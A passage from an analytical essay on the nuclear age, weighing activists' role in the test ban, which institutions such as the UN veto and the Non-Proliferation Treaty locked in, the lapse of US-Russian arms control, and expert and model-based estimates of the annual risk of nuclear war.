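Lawrence Wittner, the leading historian of the disarmament movement, gives activists much of the credit for the test ban. He quotes Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who thought that Pauling and two protest groups had influenced Kennedy more than the government's arms control officials had. Wiesner was well placed to know but hardly neutral, since he had attended Pugwash meetings. Norman Cousins, a founder of the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the treaty.

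In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists made a difference because contacts such as the Pugwash conferences carried ideas into the Soviet government, where one well-connected physicist could have more influence than a crowd. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors as a partial substitute for inspectors, and Khrushchev offered to accept some that December. This is the best-documented case of Pugwash influencing the negotiations, but the final test ban treaty did not use the idea because it did not ban underground tests. McMaster University's claim that Pugwash played a "crucial role" in the treaty goes beyond this evidence.

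Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried to influence Khrushchev more directly. In 1961 he asked Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev, who wanted to test, told him to leave politics to the politicians. In 1962 Sakharov urged a Soviet minister to revive the idea of a partial ban, and later heard that Khrushchev had liked it. But Khrushchev was already looking for an agreement by then, so Sakharov's advice may not have influenced him.

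Other historians explain the treaty by the two governments' own interests. Both had just finished large series of tests. Kennedy hoped a ban would slow the spread of the bomb, above all to China, an aim that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with the Chinese, and after Cuba he wanted better relations with the West. The dates support this explanation of why agreement came in 1963. The partial ban had been on offer for almost a year, and the protest movement was no stronger in July 1963 than when Khrushchev rejected the offer.

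State interest explains the 1958 halt in nuclear testing less well. Eisenhower stopped testing against the advice of many of his weapons experts, without the fear of a recent near-war to push him, and he named world opinion as a reason. Without the protests against fallout, Khrushchev might not have been offered a partial ban to accept.

The test ban spared people a good deal of radiation and improved relations between the two countries, but both went on adding to their arsenals. Even if activists deserve all the credit for the ban, it probably had little effect on the chance of nuclear war.

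### The same outcome without the warnings

Leaders learned what nuclear weapons could do largely from sources other than Russell, Pauling and the *Bulletin*. The historian David Holloway describes how, in March 1954, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and three colleagues warned their government that a war with hydrogen bombs could end life on Earth. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that month that a new world war would destroy civilisation. His colleagues made him retract it, but by 1956 Khrushchev was telling his party that war was no longer inevitable. Eisenhower had his own briefings. So if fear of the bomb made leaders cautious over Cuba, most of that fear could have come from weapons scientists' private advice, even without the public warnings.

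America's allies would also have had to object to atomic war in Asia without prompting from campaigners. That seems likely, given where they lived and that Attlee was already objecting in 1950.

For the danger to have been averted without the protests, Eisenhower and Dulles's effort in the later 1950s to make small nuclear weapons ordinary would still have had to fail, and this is the hardest condition to meet. If the effort had succeeded, commanders in 1958 might have had permission to strike Chinese airfields with them, and commanders in 1962 might have regarded the short-range nuclear weapons around Cuba as normal equipment. The public warnings probably did the most good in this period, by making first use harder to justify.

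No document can confirm that deliberate restraint made the difference. The minutes record officials' objections, but not which of them would have been enough alone, and when one side gives way early, as in Korea, nobody has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Records of Chinese and Soviet decisions are also much less complete than American ones. The evidence supports the claim that American leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and somewhat less firmly the claim that deliberate choices helped prevent it. The warnings did influence choices about testing, and they plausibly contributed to the taboo against nuclear use, but their influence on decisions during the Cuban missile crisis is unproven.

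## Which institutions and rules of the early nuclear age lasted

A generation can be decisive even without a disaster, by setting up arrangements that its successors find very hard to undo. The scientists of 1946 feared such lock-in. Establishing it requires showing that an arrangement persisted, that different early choices would have changed it, and that it is now hard to reverse. Persistence alone proves little, because the arrangement may have been coming anyway, or may last only because the people who could change it prefer it.

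### The Security Council veto

The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can each veto its substantive decisions. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. Smaller countries objected to it at the San Francisco conference that spring, but fifty governments signed the Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the Trinity test.

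The UN Security Council veto has lasted 81 years. Amending the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the members to agree, including all five permanent ones, so each of the five can block the abolition of its own veto. Early choices also affected what the veto covers. The Soviet Union had wanted a veto even over what the Council could discuss, and gave way only in June 1945. The veto is therefore a good example of lock-in, but the bomb had nothing to do with it, and hardly any of the delegates who negotiated the Charter knew the bomb existed.

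The permanent seats on the UN Security Council date from 1945, but they are not a result of the atomic bomb. The permanent members are also the five countries that international law recognises as nuclear powers, though the two groups did not match until 1971. Before then, China's seat was held by the government on Taiwan, which never had a nuclear weapon, and not by the government in Beijing, which had tested one in 1964.

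In November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and American presidents promised to reform the United Nations. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) does not mention the veto.

### National ownership of the weapons

Since the Baruch Plan failed, every nuclear weapon has belonged to a national government, and nine governments now have them. But the negotiators' choices in 1946 probably did not affect this outcome, because Stalin was determined to have his own bomb.

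Individual countries have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia after the Soviet Union broke up. The nine nuclear-armed countries would find it much harder to disarm together, because each would have to trust the others not to hide a few bombs.

Governments are also spending heavily on new weapons. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) quotes Laura Boldrini, an Italian member of parliament, as saying that some of the new systems are meant to stay in service until 2085, and others beyond 2100. She concluded that their buyers "have already written the future". That goes too far, because governments can scrap a weapon before its design life ends. Between 1988 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union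 destroyed 2,692 missiles, many only a few years old, under a single treaty.

### Secrecy and the president's sole authority

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covers nearly all information about making bombs and the explosive material for them. Normally a document becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but restricted data is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from public sources, until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

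American courts have never settled whether the government can enforce this rule against private citizens. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

The act was strict partly because of its timing. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had milder secrecy rules, but Congress tightened them after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The act stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and decided in January 1947 to make its own. But every country with nuclear weapons keeps their designs secret, so the United States would surely have had some such law anyway. Congress can also change the act by an ordinary vote, as it did in 1954 to let companies build reactors and in 1958 to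 let the government share weapon designs with Britain again. Secrecy is easier to end than to restore, because people cannot be made to forget a published design.

The president's power to order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement has lasted equally long. An aide carrying a briefcase of attack options accompanies the president everywhere. To order an attack, the president calls the Pentagon, proves his identity with a code from a card, and picks an option. The order can reach missile crews within minutes. Advisers can argue and officers can refuse an order they consider illegal, but nobody can overrule the president. The power to start a nuclear attack has not always been the president's alone, because in the late 1950s Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to fire if an attack cut them off from Washington.

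Truman's decision to reserve the use of atomic bombs to the president clearly mattered at first, because the army was ready to go on dropping them on Japan as they became available. Later presidents might have claimed the same authority once missiles left them only minutes to decide. On paper, a president could end sole authority simply by ordering that a second official must consent. Members of Congress have proposed bills since 2016 that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war, but none has passed. Some lawyers think such a law would violate the president's powers as commander-in-chief. Sole authority has lasted mainly because presidents do not want to give it up and Congress has not made them.

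### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953, and it opened in Vienna in 1957. He had imagined a bank to which the nuclear powers would contribute uranium for peaceful use. Little came of the bank, and the agency's most important job became inspecting civilian nuclear plants to make sure nobody diverts material to bombs. Governments declare what nuclear material they have. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers, install cameras in plants, and compare their results with the records.

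This is close to the inspection system that the American consultants rejected in 1946, and some of their fears came true. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, which lets the agency look for undeclared activities in countries that accept it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency still depends on the cooperation of the countries it inspects. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nobody outside Iran is sure what happened to more than 400 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

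The International Atomic Energy Agency has lasted for nearly seventy years. President Eisenhower proposed it, and a different American president might have proposed something else or nothing. But the agency has survived because most governments find it useful. Its members could weaken or replace it, and any country can leave, as North Korea did in 1994.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's list of five

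The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI requires the five to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. The treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties.

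The Non-Proliferation Treaty's list of five nuclear-weapon states is almost impossible to amend, because any of the five can block a change. For most of the treaty's life, the list has not matched the countries that actually have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever joining the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty has fixed which countries legally count as nuclear-weapon states, but it cannot fix how many countries have bombs, since a member can leave with three months' notice. The *Bulletin* reports that European countries are debating how to deter attacks without American help, including by preparing to build bombs quickly, and that South Korea and Japan are having similar debates.

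Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The number was six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which tested a device in 1974 but had not yet built an arsenal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some credit for this, as do American promises to defend allies. Many countries also did not want a bomb. The treaty has the best claim of any arrangement begun in the nuclear age to have changed the course of events, though the claim is hard to prove.

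Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet every five years or so to review progress. The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the breakdown mainly to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document to a decision. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement to improve the review procedure.

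The changes to the draft are better evidence about lock-in than the draft's failure, because they show the five nuclear powers protecting a privilege that the treaty had described as temporary. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted or weakened passages included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

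The treaty and its obligations remain in force whether or not a conference succeeds. But Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and the next conference is not until 2031. If many countries conclude that the five nuclear-weapon states will never disarm, they will have less reason to keep their own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### The limits that lapsed

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arsenals only after the early nuclear age, and those limits have not lasted. The table is based on histories by the Arms Control Association and on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

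| Agreement | Signed | Limits | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Missile defences | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,250 missile launchers and bombers each | Never took effect |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019 |
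| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The agreements of the 1970s capped launchers but not warheads, so both countries could keep adding warheads to each missile. Deep cuts came only when relations improved in the late 1980s and the Cold War ended. Woolf thinks the two governments had decided by then that they needed fewer weapons, and used the treaties to record the lower numbers. If she is right, the treaties did not cause most of the reductions, though their inspections gave each side evidence that the other was making them.

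Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump called this a good idea. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the U.S. government never formally replied. The United States wanted a broader treaty that would also cover Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join until the United States and Russia, which have far more weapons, make cuts first.

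No binding agreement has replaced New START. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did, but nobody now inspects either side. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made the same declaration in 2022 and also committed then to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. In July, Woolf had suggested reissuing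 such statements as a sensible first step while there are no treaties.

The two countries also had no treaty in force capping their long-range missiles and bombers between October 1977 and December 1994, though for much of that time both said they would respect SALT II. The world's stockpile peaked in those years, and the end of New START has not brought back the warheads the two countries have dismantled since then. But *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites estimates that they could put hundreds of stored warheads back on their missiles and bombers.

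### Nuclear testing

The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests has lasted better, since even the countries that refused to sign it stopped such tests decades ago.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban nuclear explosions underground as well. It has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but it cannot take effect until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China. In the meantime, governments are voluntarily refraining from testing. The United States last tested in 1992. According to Hall's *30 years later* (2026), China stopped in 1996, India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea, the only country to test in this century, in 2017. The nine years since then are the longest period without a confirmed nuclear explosion since 1945.

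This restraint is now in doubt. The United States has accused China of a very small test in June 2020, and Russia of similar ones. Both deny it, and the seismic evidence about the Chinese event is inconclusive. Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, which could settle such accusations, but it is not yet in force. One American test would probably lead other countries to test too, which could end thirty years of restraint within a few months.

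### What eighty years can show about the very long run

To be decisive in Parfit's sense, a generation has to affect the whole human future, which could last many thousands of years. The oldest of these arrangements has lasted about eighty years. The table shows how likely an arrangement would be to last eighty years and a thousand years if its chance of ending were the same every year.

| Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 80 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
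|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

An arrangement with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ending each year is only about twice as likely to survive eighty years as one with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Yet the first would probably last a millennium, and the second almost certainly would not. The record so far can therefore show that an arrangement is not fragile, but it is very weak evidence that the arrangement is permanent.

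The assumption of a constant chance is also generous, because all eighty years passed under much the same leading powers, and arrangements tend to end when such powers fall or change their minds. In 1922 five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that fixed the ratios of their battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The League of Nations required unanimity for most Council decisions, but its members still dissolved it after 26 years because they preferred to start again.

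One can therefore argue that the surviving nuclear arrangements last only because strong governments benefit from them and keep choosing them. New START shows how quickly a long-standing practice can end when those governments stop choosing it. Governments have adapted even the veto. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members, but the government in Beijing took over the first seat in 1971 and Russia the second in 1991. Since governments can change who holds a veto without amending the Charter, they could probably find a way around the veto itself if enough of them wanted to.

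The strongest reply is that the five nuclear powers can use their privileged status to preserve it. They can block amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their weapons make it dangerous for anyone to force them to disarm. The arrangement is therefore harder to reverse than an ordinary policy, but it protects the five only while they remain strong and the other members stay in the treaty.

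As Anders argued, knowledge of how to make a bomb is the most likely thing to last, but no choice made in 1945 could have kept that knowledge from other industrial countries for long.

An arrangement can have permanent effects even if it doesn't last. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear powers low, and so prevented a war from which humanity would never have recovered, then the people who negotiated it in the 1960s shaped the whole future, even if the treaty collapses in 2031. They would have been decisive because they prevented a war rather than because their rules survived, so the case for calling them decisive depends on how likely such a war was.

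## Continuing risk: a small chance of war every year

On the continuing-risk reading, a small chance of nuclear war each year adds up to a large chance over enough years. The reading doesn't require war to be likely this year, or to have been likely in most years of the Cold War. It depends on how small the yearly chance is and on whether that chance will ever fall close to zero.

### From one year to a century

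The annual hazard, *p*, is the probability that a nuclear war starts in a given year if none has started before. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one war in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one war is about 1 per cent over a decade, 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Because the likelihood of nuclear war depends on the period considered, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* recommends asking about the chance each year.

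A 2 per cent chance of war each year adds up to a 26 per cent chance over 15 years (1 − 0.98^15). A 0.3 per cent chance each year gives the same total over 100 years (1 − 0.997^100). A short dangerous period, such as the one between the first Soviet bomb and the test ban, could therefore carry as much risk as a quiet century. People would probably feel in great danger during the short period but might hardly think about the risk during the quiet century.

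The formula assumes the same hazard every year, but the hazard rose in October 1962 and fell afterwards. An easy correction is to give each year its own hazard and multiply the chances of avoiding war in each year. When the hazards are small enough, their sum is close to the total chance of war.

Uncertainty about *p* is harder to allow for, because putting an average guess into the formula exaggerates the long-run danger. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent. The average is about 1 per cent, which gives a 64 per cent chance of war in a century. But the two possible values of *p* give chances of 87 per cent and 2 per cent, which average only 44 per cent. The exaggeration can be large when people are as uncertain as they are about nuclear war.

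### What forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. The survey asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, or about 0.24 per cent a year. The median superforecaster said 1 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent a year. If those annual rates lasted for a century, the total chance would be 22 per cent by the experts' estimate and 5 per cent by the superforecasters'.

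The experts' own estimates were further apart than the two medians. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5 per cent or more, equivalent to at least about 1 per cent a year. Those with high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, new weapons and weaker arms control. Those with low estimates cited deterrence and better safety systems, and some thought that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities.

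Superforecasters have outperformed experts in past contests, but most of the evidence for their skill concerns events one to six months ahead. Nobody has a track record of predicting nuclear wars over twenty years. The experts may know more about how crises develop, but they may also overestimate a danger they have spent their careers studying. The fivefold gap between the two groups' medians is better evidence that the risk is poorly understood than that either group is right.

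Earlier surveys gave higher figures partly because they covered smaller events. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts how likely any nuclear attack was in the next ten years, and the median answer was 20 per cent, or 2.2 per cent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast several kinds of catastrophe. The median forecasts for a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity come to about 0.11 per cent a year among experts and 0.06 per cent among superforecasters.

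Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events would change the forecasts. Fighting between Russia and NATO would roughly triple the median expert's estimate. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the median expert thought 25 per cent likely by 2030, would slightly more than double it. These figures reflect more than the effects of the events themselves, because an invasion would also be a sign that relations were already very bad. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests that forecasting could also help governments keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear.

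For policies, the researchers told participants to count only the direct effect on the danger.

| Policy | Cut in risk, median expert | Cut in risk, median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis link between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Each state reviews how its own weapons could go off or be fired by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Shared rules on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% |
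| All nuclear-armed states ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 10% | 5% |
| United States ends the president's sole authority | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty to stop making explosive material for bombs | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

The crisis link would extend the idea of the 1963 hotline to all nine nuclear powers. Doubters replied that some governments have not used the hotlines they already have, and the experts gave the link only a 15 per cent chance of adoption. About one expert in twelve thought that ending sole authority would increase the danger by slowing the American response or making American threats less credible. Even if governments adopted all six policies and cut the risk to half the experts' estimate, it would add up to about 11 per cent over a century.

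The estimated effects of the policies are judgements, with no past nuclear war to test them against. Few of the participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. According to the Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), Alexander Sorg presented an article at Harvard in October 2025 that was based on the survey and gave the same medians for experts and superforecasters.

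### Building an estimate from its parts

Another way to estimate the hazard is to divide the path to war into steps and estimate the chance of each. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, did this in 2008 for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. He multiplied four numbers:

- Events that could lead to such a crisis happen about 0.06 times a year, or three times in fifty years.
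- One in three of them becomes a crisis like Cuba.
- Between 10 and 50 per cent of such crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.
- Between 10 and 50 per cent of those uses escalate to full-scale war.

The resulting estimate is between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists the three events behind the first number: the Cuban crisis itself, President Ronald Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the first became a crisis of the Cuban kind, so the "one in three" is based on a single case. The last two numbers have no historical record to support them, and they account for the estimate's whole 25-fold range.

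Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start. But that holds only if his estimate for this one path is reliable. If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leads to nuclear use one time in a hundred, rather than at least one in ten, the hazard from this path is well below his range, and the total hazard might be too.

Engineers use fault trees to work out how failures of separate parts could make a whole system, such as a reactor, fail. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen together, and roughly add the probabilities of failures that would each be enough alone. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds a fault tree for a war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack.

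In the American system the paper describes, officers hold a conference and investigate when one kind of sensor gives a warning. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, they hold another conference. If the officers are highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have half an hour to decide, or almost no time if the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine. The model has separate branches for calm periods and crises, and for ordinary false alarms and terrorist attacks that look like the start of a war.

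There is little data for such a model. Barrett and colleagues took the frequency of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russian procedures work in much the same way. They also drew on Hellman's work for the probability of a crisis, so the two models are not independent evidence. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, about half of the tree no longer applies.

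Baum and colleagues tried to cover every path to nuclear war between states. Their fault tree model has 14 scenarios, in which a government either knowingly strikes first or wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. They compiled 60 historical incidents but gave no probability of war, because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Fault trees work better for reactors because engineers can test valves and pumps many times, whereas nobody can rerun a nuclear crisis to see how often a president would launch nuclear weapons.

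Hellman now prefers a simpler argument for a first estimate. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he considers annual risks of war of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years. At 0.1 per cent, present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war, and he thinks that is too optimistic. This leaves an estimate of about 1 per cent, with a range of 0.3 to 3 per cent.

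Hellman uses evidence to reject an annual risk of 10 per cent, but he relies on intuition to reject 0.1 per cent. He says most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally polled share that intuition, but it is still an intuition. The median superforecaster's estimate is half the 0.1 per cent that Hellman rejects as too low, even though it includes wars too small to count in his.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance per century |
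|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 22% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Hellman, later | Any full-scale nuclear war | 0.3–3% | 26–95% |

The chances per century are calculated for a constant annual risk. Together, the estimates make an annual risk of a few tenths of a per cent reasonable, but they do not rule out one ten times lower.

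### The position in 2026

In January 2026 the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. The board noted that military operations in three regions had carried a risk of nuclear escalation in 2025, and that nuclear rivals had almost stopped talking to one another about how to avoid a nuclear war.

One of those conflicts was between India and Pakistan, which fought for 88 hours in May 2025 after a terrorist attack in India. According to Bunn, the fighting included the deepest strikes between them in fifty years. Each side attacked the other in ways it had previously avoided, and a government that has survived one such exchange may take a greater risk in the next.

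The most alarming official estimate from the war in Ukraine dates from 2022, when, Bunn reports, American agencies put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if a Ukrainian offensive threatened Crimea. The estimate applied only if the offensive got that far, which it did not. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the danger before the war to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and during it to playing once a year. Taken literally, with one bullet in six chambers, this means the annual risk rose from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent. Four years at 17 per cent would give slightly more than an even chance of nuclear war.

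According to Bunn, China has more than tripled its nuclear force, which no treaty limits. This could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. A larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike, so China would have less reason to fire early in a crisis. But American planners may now want enough weapons to deter Russia and China at once, which could prompt Russia and China to build more. The American and Russian arsenals, the two largest, have also had no treaty limits since New START expired in February.

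The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026, in the text that Xinhua published, has only two sentences on nuclear weapons. The first, that nuclear war must never be fought, repeats what Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in November 1985. The second promises a dialogue, which is also to cover preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the declaration does not mention Ukraine, Iran or Taiwan, where such risks might arise. According to Reuters, Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

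The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed in 2024 would probably have given the summit little weight, because the median participant said that a summit between adversaries would not change their forecast at all. The promised dialogue could matter more if it produced something like the crisis link. The Chinese foreign minister said that officials from the three countries would keep in contact.

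### Whether the danger will pass

Parfit and Ord both accept that humanity is in great danger now, but they expect the danger to end. The hypothesis that risk is high for a limited period and much lower afterwards is called the time of perils, a phrase the astronomer Carl Sagan used in 1994. Its supporters usually give three reasons. People may settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. Richer societies may spend more on safety. People may also become wise enough to handle the power they have.

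The philosopher David Thorstad showed in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) how much the value of reducing extinction risk depends on this hypothesis. Suppose every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If people survive this century, they can expect 1/*r* centuries, counting this one, with a total value of *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*, so the benefit is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half the value of one century, whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 600, because a higher risk means that halving it prevents extinction more often, but also that the future saved is shorter.

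The benefit is much larger if the danger soon passes. If the risk falls to a much lower level, *l*, after this century, survivors can expect to last another 1/*l* centuries, and the benefit becomes *fv* × *r*/*l*. With Ord's 1 in 6 for this century and 1 in 10,000 for each later one, the same effort is worth about 1,700 times as much. But if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries at 1 in 6, the benefit shrinks to about a fifth of that, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

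Thorstad concludes that people cannot show that preventing extinction is enormously important just by arguing that the risk is high. They also need good evidence that the risk will soon fall and stay very low, and he finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing.

Those reasons are also weak when applied to nuclear war. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars would keep the species alive after a war on Earth, but it would not make the war less likely. The superpowers grew richer both while building their arsenals up to 70,000 warheads and while dismantling most of them. Growing wisdom is hard to reconcile with the loss of treaties that took decades to negotiate. As Anders argued in the 1950s, governments that give up their bombs will still know how to make them.

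Lasting peace is possible even if the yearly risk of nuclear war never reaches zero. If the risk stays at 0.24 per cent for ever, a war that kills 10 million people will almost certainly happen eventually. But if it starts at 0.24 per cent and falls each year by 1 per cent of its current value, the chance that such a war ever happens is only about 21 per cent. Humanity has a chance of avoiding nuclear war for ever only if the sum of the yearly risks over all future years is finite. A supporter of the time of perils hypothesis therefore needs a reason to expect the risk to keep falling. They don't need to show that it will reach zero, but one successful treaty is not enough.

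### What becomes of the decisive generation

At a constant 0.24 per cent a year, each generation of 25 years faces about a 6 per cent chance of a war that kills 10 million people. No generation stands out, since the chance that the first such war comes in a given generation is 5.9 per cent for the first, 5.6 per cent for the second and 5.2 per cent for the third. A generation that avoids war leaves the same danger to the next, so it has gained time without settling whether humanity survives. Einstein's claim that people were deciding mankind's destiny in 1946 would then be true of every other year as well.

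A generation could still become decisive by permanently ending the risk of nuclear war, or by fighting one from which humanity never recovered. Ending the risk would require an arrangement that outlasted the governments that made it. A war without recovery is less likely than nuclear war in general. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Even if one nuclear war in fifty did permanent damage, the experts' estimate of the annual risk of war would imply only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of such damage each year.

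The actual risk has not been constant, and Hellman thinks it peaked during the Cuban crisis. If it was 2 per cent a year for the fifteen years around that peak and 0.3 per cent a year afterwards, people in those fifteen years faced several times as much danger as people in any later period of the same length. They would have had more to lose by a mistake than their successors, but the total risk over the following century would be just as large.

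## Whether our own survival is evidence that the danger was small

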